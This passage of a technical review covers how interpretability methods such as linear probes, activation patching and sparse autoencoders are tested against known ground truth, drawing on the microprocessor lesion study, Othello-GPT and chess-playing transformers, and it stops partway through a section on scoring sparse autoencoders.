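# Testing interpretability methods on systems with measurable ground truth

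## Why interpretability methods need known answers to be checked against

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets by repeated correction on examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the data but not the resulting computation, and a person cannot understand that computation by reading a list of several billion parameters. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover it. An interpretability method uses a network's internals, or its response to changed inputs, to explain what the network represents or how it computes its output.

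Much of the current work concerns language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the methods are hardest to check on these models. Suppose a researcher applies a method to a language model and concludes that a certain pattern of internal numbers stands for "this statement is false". To check this, the researcher would need another way of knowing what the pattern stands for, and usually there isn't one. The researcher can then only judge whether the explanation sounds sensible and fits the examples they happened to look at. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often validate methods by "intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that are faithful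 to a network's computation from those that are merely plausible, and a reader can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful.

Expert opinion is an unreliable substitute for a known answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined the practice of grading automated interpretability systems by whether they reproduce explanations published by human experts. Those explanations could be subjective or incomplete, and a system built on a language model could reach the published answer from memory or by an informed guess.

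Plausible explanations are also easy to produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, reported brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects equivalent cases from AI. Most of the standard interpretability methods have produced plausible-looking explanations of networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing.

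### The methods and what each would have to get right

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. We write $h$ for the activations at one layer and one position in the input. In a large language model, $h$ has thousands of entries.

The simplest way to find out whether $h$ contains some piece of information is to train a linear probe, a small model that predicts a property $y$ from $h$:

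$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

The researcher fits $W$ and $b$ on examples where $y$ is already known, without changing the network. The function $g$ leaves its input unchanged when $y$ is a quantity and turns scores into probabilities when $y$ is a category. For quantities, the usual score is R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. An R-squared of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. For yes-or-no properties, a common score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe finds). F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high.

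A good score shows only that the property is present in $h$ in a form that a linear formula can extract. It doesn't show that the network uses the property, which is the stronger conclusion researchers often want. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration with BERT, an early language model, with randomised parameters. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a probe to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. The probe did better than chance, even though the random network had learned nothing about sentiment. Presumably the network still preserved enough information about the original words for the probe to learn from.

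A steering vector tests influence instead of presence. The researcher picks a direction $v$, adds it while the network is running, and lets the computation continue:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over inputs that have some property and subtract the average over inputs that lack it. To count as correct, the vector must change the output in the intended way and by roughly the intended amount, without changing much else. If the intended change is "more polite", someone has to judge how polite the output is.

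Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest version uses a derivative, $a_i = |\partial f / \partial x_i|$, which estimates how much the output $f$ would change if input $x_i$ changed slightly. For a function such as $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, with a third input $x_3$ that has no effect, we can read the correct scores of 3, 1 and 0 from the formula. A trained network has no such short formula to check the scores against, and Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

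Activation patching locates the components that carry an effect. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on the Eiffel Tower prompt but overwrites the activations of one component with the stored ones. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carried some of the difference. Let $M$ be the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris", $x_1$ the Eiffel Tower prompt and $x_2$ the Colosseum prompt:

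$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M(x_1 \text{ patched from } x_2) - M(x_1)}{M(x_2) - M(x_1)}$$

A value near 1 means that the patch reproduced nearly the whole difference, and a value near 0 means that it had almost no effect. Values can also fall outside this range, which makes the score harder to interpret. Components with high scores are candidates for a circuit, a subset of the network's components said to account for a particular behaviour. If the circuit is correct, the behaviour should persist when the researcher disables everything else and break when the circuit itself is disabled. The explanation of what each component does must also match the network's computation, which neither test establishes.

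A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the dictionary, usually with several times as many directions as $h$ has entries, and $z$ gives the amount of each direction. In the standard version, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. A person or another model then names an entry based on the inputs that activate it, for example "legal language". The SAE is right, in the sense most users care about, only if its directions are the units in which the network computes. The training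 objective doesn't directly reward this, and nobody has a list of a language model's true units to compare with.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) lists the typical failures: an SAE feature can respond selectively to a concept without having a causal role, patching can locate information without identifying what it is, and a probe can pick up correlations that the network never uses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and finds that none clearly meets all three criteria. These ratings are the paper's own judgements, not measurements, but they agree with the rest of this literature.

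Such failures are hard to notice because the procedure still runs and gives a reasonable-looking number. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, documents six cases from one research programme on how language models refuse requests. In one case, an instrument measured how far a given direction in the activations lay within a small set of directions associated with moral content. Testing it on directions already known to be moral showed that it could not detect moral content at the position where the model settles whether to refuse. Those directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47 there, below the bar of 0.557 set from random directions. Without this check, a researcher who saw a low score for the refusal direction at that position would naturally have concluded that refusal has little to do with morality.

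### Known state, measured output and known mechanism

Ground truth is an answer that someone can establish independently of the method under test. Some tasks supply it in quantity. In a measurable domain, a rule, an instrument or an equation can check the states or the outputs without human judgement. Exactly what it can check varies, though, and three kinds of ground truth need separate names:

- Known state is ground truth about the world that the model processes. The rules of chess determine which piece stands on which square after every move, so a researcher can score a probe for the square e4 against the actual board.
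- Measured output is ground truth about what the model produces. If a network predicts the path of a car, the speed along that path follows from the predicted positions by arithmetic, and so does the effect of a steering vector that is supposed to make the car go faster.
- Known mechanism is ground truth about the computation inside the network. It is available only when somebody built or trained the network to contain that computation.

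Games and physics provide plenty of the first two, but no number of them amounts to a known mechanism.

Two networks could predict the height of a dropped ball in different ways. For a ball dropped from 20 metres, one might compute $20 - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, with $g$ equal to 9.8 metres per second squared, while the other might interpolate between heights stored from its training examples. Both predict 15.1 metres after one second. Ignoring air resistance, a camera would record the ball at that height, which confirms both predictions but can't show which network uses which method.

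Knowing the state of the ball is of limited help in telling how a network predicts its fall. The ball's speed at each moment is $gt$, a multiple of the elapsed time, which is part of the input. If the lookup network keeps the elapsed time in its activations, a linear probe will recover the speed with an R-squared near 1, even though the network never computes a speed. Testing longer drops would distinguish the lookup network from the one that uses the formula, because the lookup table runs out. But it would not distinguish the formula network from a third network that moves the ball forward in short steps, updating speed and height each time. Under constant gravity, the right update rule gives exactly the same heights as the formula at every step, however long the ball falls.

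The same difficulty arises in real research. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied how a transformer, the network design behind most language models, predicts the motion of a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. They knew the exact equation of motion, $\ddot{x} + 2\gamma\dot{x} + \omega_0^2 x = 0$, where $\gamma$ is the damping and $\omega_0$ the natural frequency, but the transformer could have used any of several numerical methods to compute the next position. The researchers worked out which intermediate quantities each method would need, looked for those quantities in the activations, and applied two correlational and two causal criteria. They concluded that the transformer uses the known matrix exponential method. This may well be correct, but they reached this conclusion with interpretability methods, so it can't also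 serve as an independent answer for testing those methods.

Even full access to a network may not be enough to identify a single correct explanation of it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several consistent interpretations. They also took two candidate algorithms and intervened on the network to test whether it responded as each algorithm would. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at more than one location in the network. Nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a large network, so we don't know how common the problem is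 at scale. But because an analysis that fits all the evidence may have a rival that fits equally well, a known mechanism has to come from the way somebody made the network.

### The microprocessor study

Neuroscience has lacked known answers to check its methods against for much longer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the field's standard methods on the MOS 6502, a processor whose workings engineers understand completely. The chip was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. An earlier project had dissolved the casing, photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running real games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them, which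 no one can do with the neurons in a brain. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

They could also write down beforehand what a satisfying explanation would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals switch on particular parts of the chip, for instance to add the contents of two small stores called registers. Adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The table compares what each analysis returned with what the chip's design shows.

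| Analysis | What it returned | What the design of the chip shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering the wiring diagram | Several transistor "types" in orderly spatial patterns | One physical type of transistor; the clusters reflect a mixture of local and global circuitry |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | Transistors that only one game needs | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Tuning curves (switching rate against screen brightness) | A few transistors strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | The tuned transistors on display have no direct relation to that brightness |
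| Correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak links between pairs, but strong coordination across the group | Very simple interactions, despite statistics much like those of neurons |
| Average activity by region | Regional rhythms resembling brain recordings | By-products of the computation that say little about the flow of information |
| Granger causality (whether one region's past helps predict another's future) | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results; in Pitfall, no influence the other way | The first finding is true; the second is false |
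| Matrix factorisation of all recordings | Six components, some of which follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they do not explain how the chip processes information |

In the lesion experiment, a causal intervention with perfect control, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, stopped two games in 200, and stopped exactly one in 186. These counts are accurate, but the transistors implement simple functions such as addition and have no special connection with any game, so it would be wrong to call those that stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors". Activation patching is closely related to this experiment, and a researcher who names a component after the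 one behaviour it disrupts can make the same mistake.

Matrix factorisation is similar to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in that both rewrite many recordings as sums of a few components. Jonas and Kording applied it to a chip and compared the six resulting components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. They found a strong match with the clock and the read-write signal. A neuroscientist who found the equivalent in a brain would usually take it as a sign that those variables matter to how the brain works. In the chip, the finding was correct about state but explained almost nothing about the mechanism.

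Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed real structure but fell well short of explaining how the processor works. More data would not have helped, because they already had all of it. They asked neuroscientists to test their methods on complex man-made systems first, because a method that fails on a chip this simple gives little reason to hope it will succeed on a brain. The commentary *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* treats knowing the answer in advance as the crucial feature of the experiment. Without that knowledge, a paper reporting transistors specific to Donkey Kong would have looked like a valid result.

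The study's authors acknowledge most of its limits. They tested what they call the naive use of largely classic techniques, on a chip that was only starting up its games, and thought lesions would have been far more meaningful if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. They also urged scepticism about generalising from a processor to a brain, which is analogue, works far more in parallel and evolved. Still, they saw little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on brains. The experiment could not test this expectation, which rests on similarities between processors and brains.

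### The proposal and the question of transfer

Applied to neural networks, the advice would be to test an interpretability method where researchers can check its answers before relying on its results for a language model. The tests would show how often the method is right and how it goes wrong. Candidates include board positions, vehicle trajectories, planetary orbits, radar signals and fluid simulations, where state or output can be measured, and networks into which somebody has deliberately put a rule. The network under test can itself be a transformer trained in much the same way as a language model, which makes the comparison closer in that respect than the one between chip and brain.

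Whether results from systems with known ground truth carry over to language models has to be tested separately. Sharkey and colleagues discuss using handcrafted networks with known ground truth to test methods, and the risk that methods that succeed on toy models will fail to generalise. Both successes and failures may not transfer. An SAE might recover chess positions but miss what matters in prose, or an attribution method might fail on an artificial signal for a reason that never arises in text. Testing transfer requires both a method's score in a domain with ground truth and some evidence of how the same method performs on a language model, which is usually much harder to get.

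## Board games: reading the position from a model's activations

In a board game, the state is known exactly after every move. A game record is a sequence of symbols, so a transformer can learn to continue it much as a language model continues a sentence. Toshniwal and colleagues proposed chess as a test case in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), but they examined only the moves their networks predicted. Later work looked for the board in the activations.

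### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, but the game record lists only where the new disc went. To work out the colour of a disc at move 30, a reader of the record has to follow all the captures up to that point.

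In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from such records. It has eight layers and computes 512 activations at each position in the sequence. Its vocabulary has 60 symbols, one for each square a player can fill, since the four central squares are occupied from the start. The researchers gave it no rules and no board, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4.

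Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 human games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the human-game version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the synthetic version's low error rate. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the synthetic training set. The retrained network still made illegal top predictions only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen.

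To find out whether the network computes the position, the researchers trained probes to predict "black", "white" or "empty" for each square. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with more than 25% on the untrained network.

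To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited the represented position and watched the predictions. They picked one square, for example a white disc at E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output there was "black":

$$h' = h - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(h), B')}{\partial h}$$

Here $B'$ is the edited board, and $L$ measures how far the probe's output $p(h)$ is from it. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers otherwise drew on unedited activations and partly restored the original board. Then they took the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The average number of errors over 1,000 positions fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, legal play can never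 reach the edited board, so the network could not have copied the right moves from a training example. The average in those cases fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues concluded from the gap in accuracy between linear and nonlinear probes that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the gap came from the choice of labels. They trained linear probes on the same synthetic network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Accuracy rose from at most 75% to 99.6%, slightly above the nonlinear probe's accuracy with black and white labels.

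A little algebra explains why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. With black as $+1$ and white as $-1$, the colour of the disc is

$$c = m \times p$$

A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of $m$ and $p$, but it can't multiply them, which is another form of the XOR problem. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself, so it recovers the colour even if the network never represents it.

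The linear probe's error rate fits this account. About 53% of squares are empty on average, and emptiness doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that gets every empty square right and guesses randomly between black and white on the rest would score about 76%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one probe direction to the activations at each layer, as with a steering vector, instead of making many small adjustments. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, versus 0.12 for the older method, and erasing a disc left 0.02 versus 0.11. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu repeated the probing in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), reached 99.5% accuracy, and found relative labels worked even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

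Li and colleagues knew the contents of every square in every position and measured their probes correctly, but still drew the wrong conclusion about the encoding. Researchers who know the state of the board can test a probe only on the labels they choose, and "black or white" is the natural choice for someone looking at a board. But the network has to find legal moves for whichever side is playing, and the rules treat both players alike, so whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is matters more than its colour. Nanda and colleagues warn of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The same error would be much harder to catch on a language model. If a linear probe for sarcasm failed, the model might not represent sarcasm linearly, or it might draw a different distinction from the one researchers labelled, and they would have no rulebook from which to work out better labels.

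### Chess, and the help a probe gets

Linear probes had given poor results on the Othello network trained on human games, according to *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024). Karvonen suspected that the human dataset was too small, and trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times the number in the Othello dataset. The networks received ordinary chess notation one character at a time. The 16-layer network produced legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes with relative labels classified the board's squares into 13 states (empty, or one of six pieces on either side) with 99.6% accuracy. Linear probes can therefore work on networks trained on human games, at least in chess.

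Editing the activations worked less cleanly in chess than in Othello. Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, and sampled new moves. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves without the edit were moves of the missing piece. But in the example Karvonen shows, deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output, which would be hard to notice without a board to compare with.

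The records also include the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. A probe separated players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the larger network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network predicts the play of weak players, and that the added direction counteracts this.

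Probes on the untrained chess network classified 74.7% of squares correctly. Much of a chessboard is empty or predictable, so the 99.6% should be compared with this baseline rather than with zero. The probe itself could also learn the property from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019).

Their example was grammar. A probe that labels "walk" as a verb might have read the word's grammatical role from the activations, or it might have memorised that "walk" usually goes with the label "verb". *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the remedy in two steps. The researcher assigns a random label to each word in the vocabulary, then relabels the whole text accordingly, so that "walk" might become a preposition everywhere. Only memorisation can solve this version.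 The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 97% on real labels and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97% is weak evidence about the network. When selectivity is low, the property may still be present, but we can't tell whether the probe exploited spurious features, as Barez and colleagues explain. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones at similar accuracy when labelling parts of speech. This is another reason to prefer the relative labels in Othello, for which a linear probe is enough.

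A probe's score on a control task can reflect the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested it was selective. The paper questions the assumption that the network's representation can't help a probe learn random labels. If the activations identify each word clearly, they make even a random word-to-label table easier to learn.

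Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the shortcut they suspect a probe is taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that take activations from a language model's written reasoning and predict whether patching them into the model will recover the correct answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The score was AUROC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

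Editing activations provides a different check on board-game probes. If a probe had computed the board state entirely by itself, the network would not use the directions the probe found, and adding them to the activations would not make the network predict the right legal moves.

### Accurate probes on incoherent models

A network might represent the board accurately in typical positions and still treat it inconsistently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised tests for this that use only the network's predictions. They first explain why checking one move at a time is a weak test. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with columns 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that always gives each of the seven columns the same probability has no information about the board, yet more than 99%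 of its predictions are legal because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues' compression test uses two different move sequences that lead to the same board, so the same continuations are legal after both. They sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after the first sequence and check whether it also accepts them after the second. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. A single disagreement counts as failure. The distinction test uses two different boards and looks at continuations that are legal on only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the network also accepts for only that board. Precision is the share of continuations the network accepts for only one board that are actually legal on only that board. Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT and to transformers they had trained on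 turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic Othello network passes almost perfectly, and the championship network fails. The researchers confirmed the difference by replacing some of each network's moves with other random legal moves. With 10% of moves replaced, the synthetic network still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, while the championship network completed 5%.

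The compression score of zero probably overstates how bad the championship network is. Its task was to predict human moves, and players who reach the same position by different routes may differ in skill or style, so a good predictor could reasonably give different probabilities after each route. Differences between players are a less plausible explanation for the network's poor result on the replacement test, because that test counts illegal moves. Earlier probe results had also suggested a problem. At the best layer, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares on the championship network, or about six per board, compared with about one per board on the synthetic network.

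The Manhattan networks are the more serious case for anyone who relies on probes. A linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the network trained on shortest routes and 99% of the time in the one trained on random walks. But the networks scored only 0.10 and 0.50, respectively, on compression. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. The probe could read the location from the activations, but the network didn't consistently base its predictions on the location alone. Language models of the time showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in a set but scored 0.21 on compression.

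### One procedure or many local rules

The synthetic network's good scores don't show how it computes the board. A person would update the position after each move, but a transformer with eight layers can't carry out up to 60 updates in sequence. In 2024, researchers who had begun to reverse-engineer the network proposed that it relies on a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example from that work, a neuron that deals with only part of one row. It responds when the latest move is A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4, and it then shifts the represented state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

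Singh and colleagues tested how far this description extends. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron responds from at most four yes-or-no questions about the true position and the latest move. In layer 5, trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R-squared above 0.7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

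A move can be legal for several reasons, such as trapping a diagonal or a row. In a more specific test, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons whose trees matched one such pattern for each square. They then compared targeted positions, where that pattern made the move legal, with control positions, where another pattern did. Outside the central area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted positions and 0.76% of the control positions. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the trees identify what these neurons do. But in over 90% of the targeted positions, the probability didn't fall that far, so other parts of the network must also support the move. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and mention separate circuits for tracking changes of ownership that don't follow simple rules.

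Whether a collection of local rules amounts to an algorithm is partly a matter of definition. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops over squares and directions, making a local check at each step. If a transformer made the same checks in parallel, with a separate neuron for each, the rules would seem unrelated to a researcher examining single neurons, even if one short description could generate them all. Finding local rules is therefore weaker evidence against a general procedure than it first appears.

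Nanda and colleagues found better evidence against the simple account, in which the network completes the board and then derives the moves from it. They compared the earliest layer at which the probes got every square right with the earliest at which the predicted moves were all legal. From about move 30, the moves were often all legal at an earlier layer than the one at which the board was complete. The network was still using the board in this half of the game, because editing its representation of the board changed the predictions, leaving an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. They suggested that several circuits contribute to the same prediction and that some of these circuits need only part of the board.

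### Other networks and illegal moves

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, asked whether the Othello results depend on one architecture. They trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello records. After training on the full synthetic dataset, every model had an illegal-move rate below 0.1%. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello.

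Yuan and Søgaard then fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar the two became. With matched positions from synthetic games, the similarities ranged from 74% to 93%. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than probes had provided, but that seems too strong, because the method compares models only with each other and not with the actual board. Two networks that process the same game could resemble each other because both encode the latest move and the stage of the game. The models had also seen only 20,000 games and still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on synthetic games. The result shows that different architectures learn similar representations of these sequences, but a probe scored against the squares tests more directly whether those representations contain a board.

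In November 2026, Cao, Hindupur and Ba's *From States to Dynamics* returned to the original synthetic network to study the rules instead of the position. The network played 1,000 games by sampling from its predicted probabilities, and 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because their figure covers only the top prediction at each step, while sampling sometimes selects unlikely moves. An error rate of about 0.2% per move is enough to produce an illegal move in 11.5% of 58-move games.

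The researchers divided illegal moves into three classes: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move legal only for the opponent. They took real games, replaced the move played with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations at that move. The probes separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94. Accuracy was 78% when classifying moves into four categories (legal and the three violations).

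The occupied-square class was the hardest to identify, with an F1 of 0.64. This is odd, because whether a square is empty is among the easiest facts to read from the network, and a board probe at the same layer was 99.4% accurate. The F1 may be low because the probe reads the activations after the network has processed the move, when the chosen square is occupied whether or not the move was legal.

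Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activations travel from one move to the next:

$$d_t = \|h_t - h_{t-1}\|$$

Steps after an illegal move tended to be shorter than steps at the same stage of legal games. The detector compares the steps just after a move with those just before it, and reached an AUROC of 0.68, or 0.75 when the researchers measured the steps in the output of a sparse autoencoder. This is better than chance but not accurate enough to rely on. At the threshold the researchers chose, the detector also flagged 37% of legal moves. The researchers inserted the illegal moves themselves, so the scores don't show how well the detector would catch the network's own mistakes. The study also didn't test whether the network uses the step length or the legality directions.

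### What the position cannot decide

The encoding of the Othello board is still under investigation, even though probes now read it almost perfectly. A standard linear probe uses 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, proposed a more economical form, in which the score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

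$$r_s^\top M(h) f_c$$

Here $r_s$ is a vector for the square and $f_c$ is a vector for the state. The matrix $M(h)$, computed linearly from the activations, binds the two. All squares share the same three state vectors. Lee and colleagues could recover the 192 linear directions from this probe's parameters, and they suggest that the directions may be projections of a more structured representation. On this view, the correction from "black and white" to "mine and theirs" was right but left out some of that structure.

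Cao and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the same data. The linear probe was 99.37% accurate, and the structured one was 99.20% accurate with a little over half as many parameters. Both predict nearly every square correctly, so checking them against the actual board does not show which is the better explanation. A researcher might prefer the structured probe because it is smaller, or because the square vectors form a pattern resembling the board, but that preference would be a judgement about explanations rather than a comparison with a known answer.

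Researchers know the exact position, so they can tell when a probe misreads squares, and they can use the rules to tell when an edit to the activations leads to the wrong moves. These checks would have caught most of the failures that make probes hard to trust on language models. But they don't reveal the right terms for describing the network's internal states or the procedure that produces those states. As with the harmonic oscillator, researchers have had to look for both with interpretability methods.

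## Board games and synthetic data: scoring sparse autoencoders

A linear probe needs labels, so it can find only what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from unlabeled activations, which is its main attraction but also makes it hard to score.

On a language model, researchers usually start with two kinds of measurement. The first is sparsity, written L0, the average number of latents (entries of $z$) that are active on an input. The second is how well $\hat{h}$ reconstructs $h$. Explained variance is the R-squared of the reconstruction. Loss recovered instead measures how much of the network's predictive ability survives when $\hat{h}$ replaces $h$:

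$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's normal prediction error, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is its error when zeros replace them.

An SAE can do well on these measurements with the wrong dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. They counted a direction as found if its cosine similarity with some dictionary entry was above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of these three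 found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design found 99.9% of them, so the data did contain enough information. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but the best found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%.

Other common tests on language models may not detect this either. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with some components held at or near random values, and these scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs on interpretability, probing and editing.

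### Scoring a dictionary against the board

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used board games to get better ground truth. They trained over 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and over 500 on a chess transformer of the same size, using the activations after the sixth of eight layers. Each SAE had 4,096 or 8,192 latents for 512-dimensional activations. Because both networks encode pieces as "mine" or "theirs", they used only positions with white to move, where "mine" always means white.

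The researchers then listed board state properties, which are yes-or-no questions about the position. The basic list for chess covers whether each of 12 kinds of piece is on each of 64 squares, which makes 768 properties. The basic list for Othello has 128. A second list for chess covers strategy, such as whether a piece is pinned or whether the player can castle.

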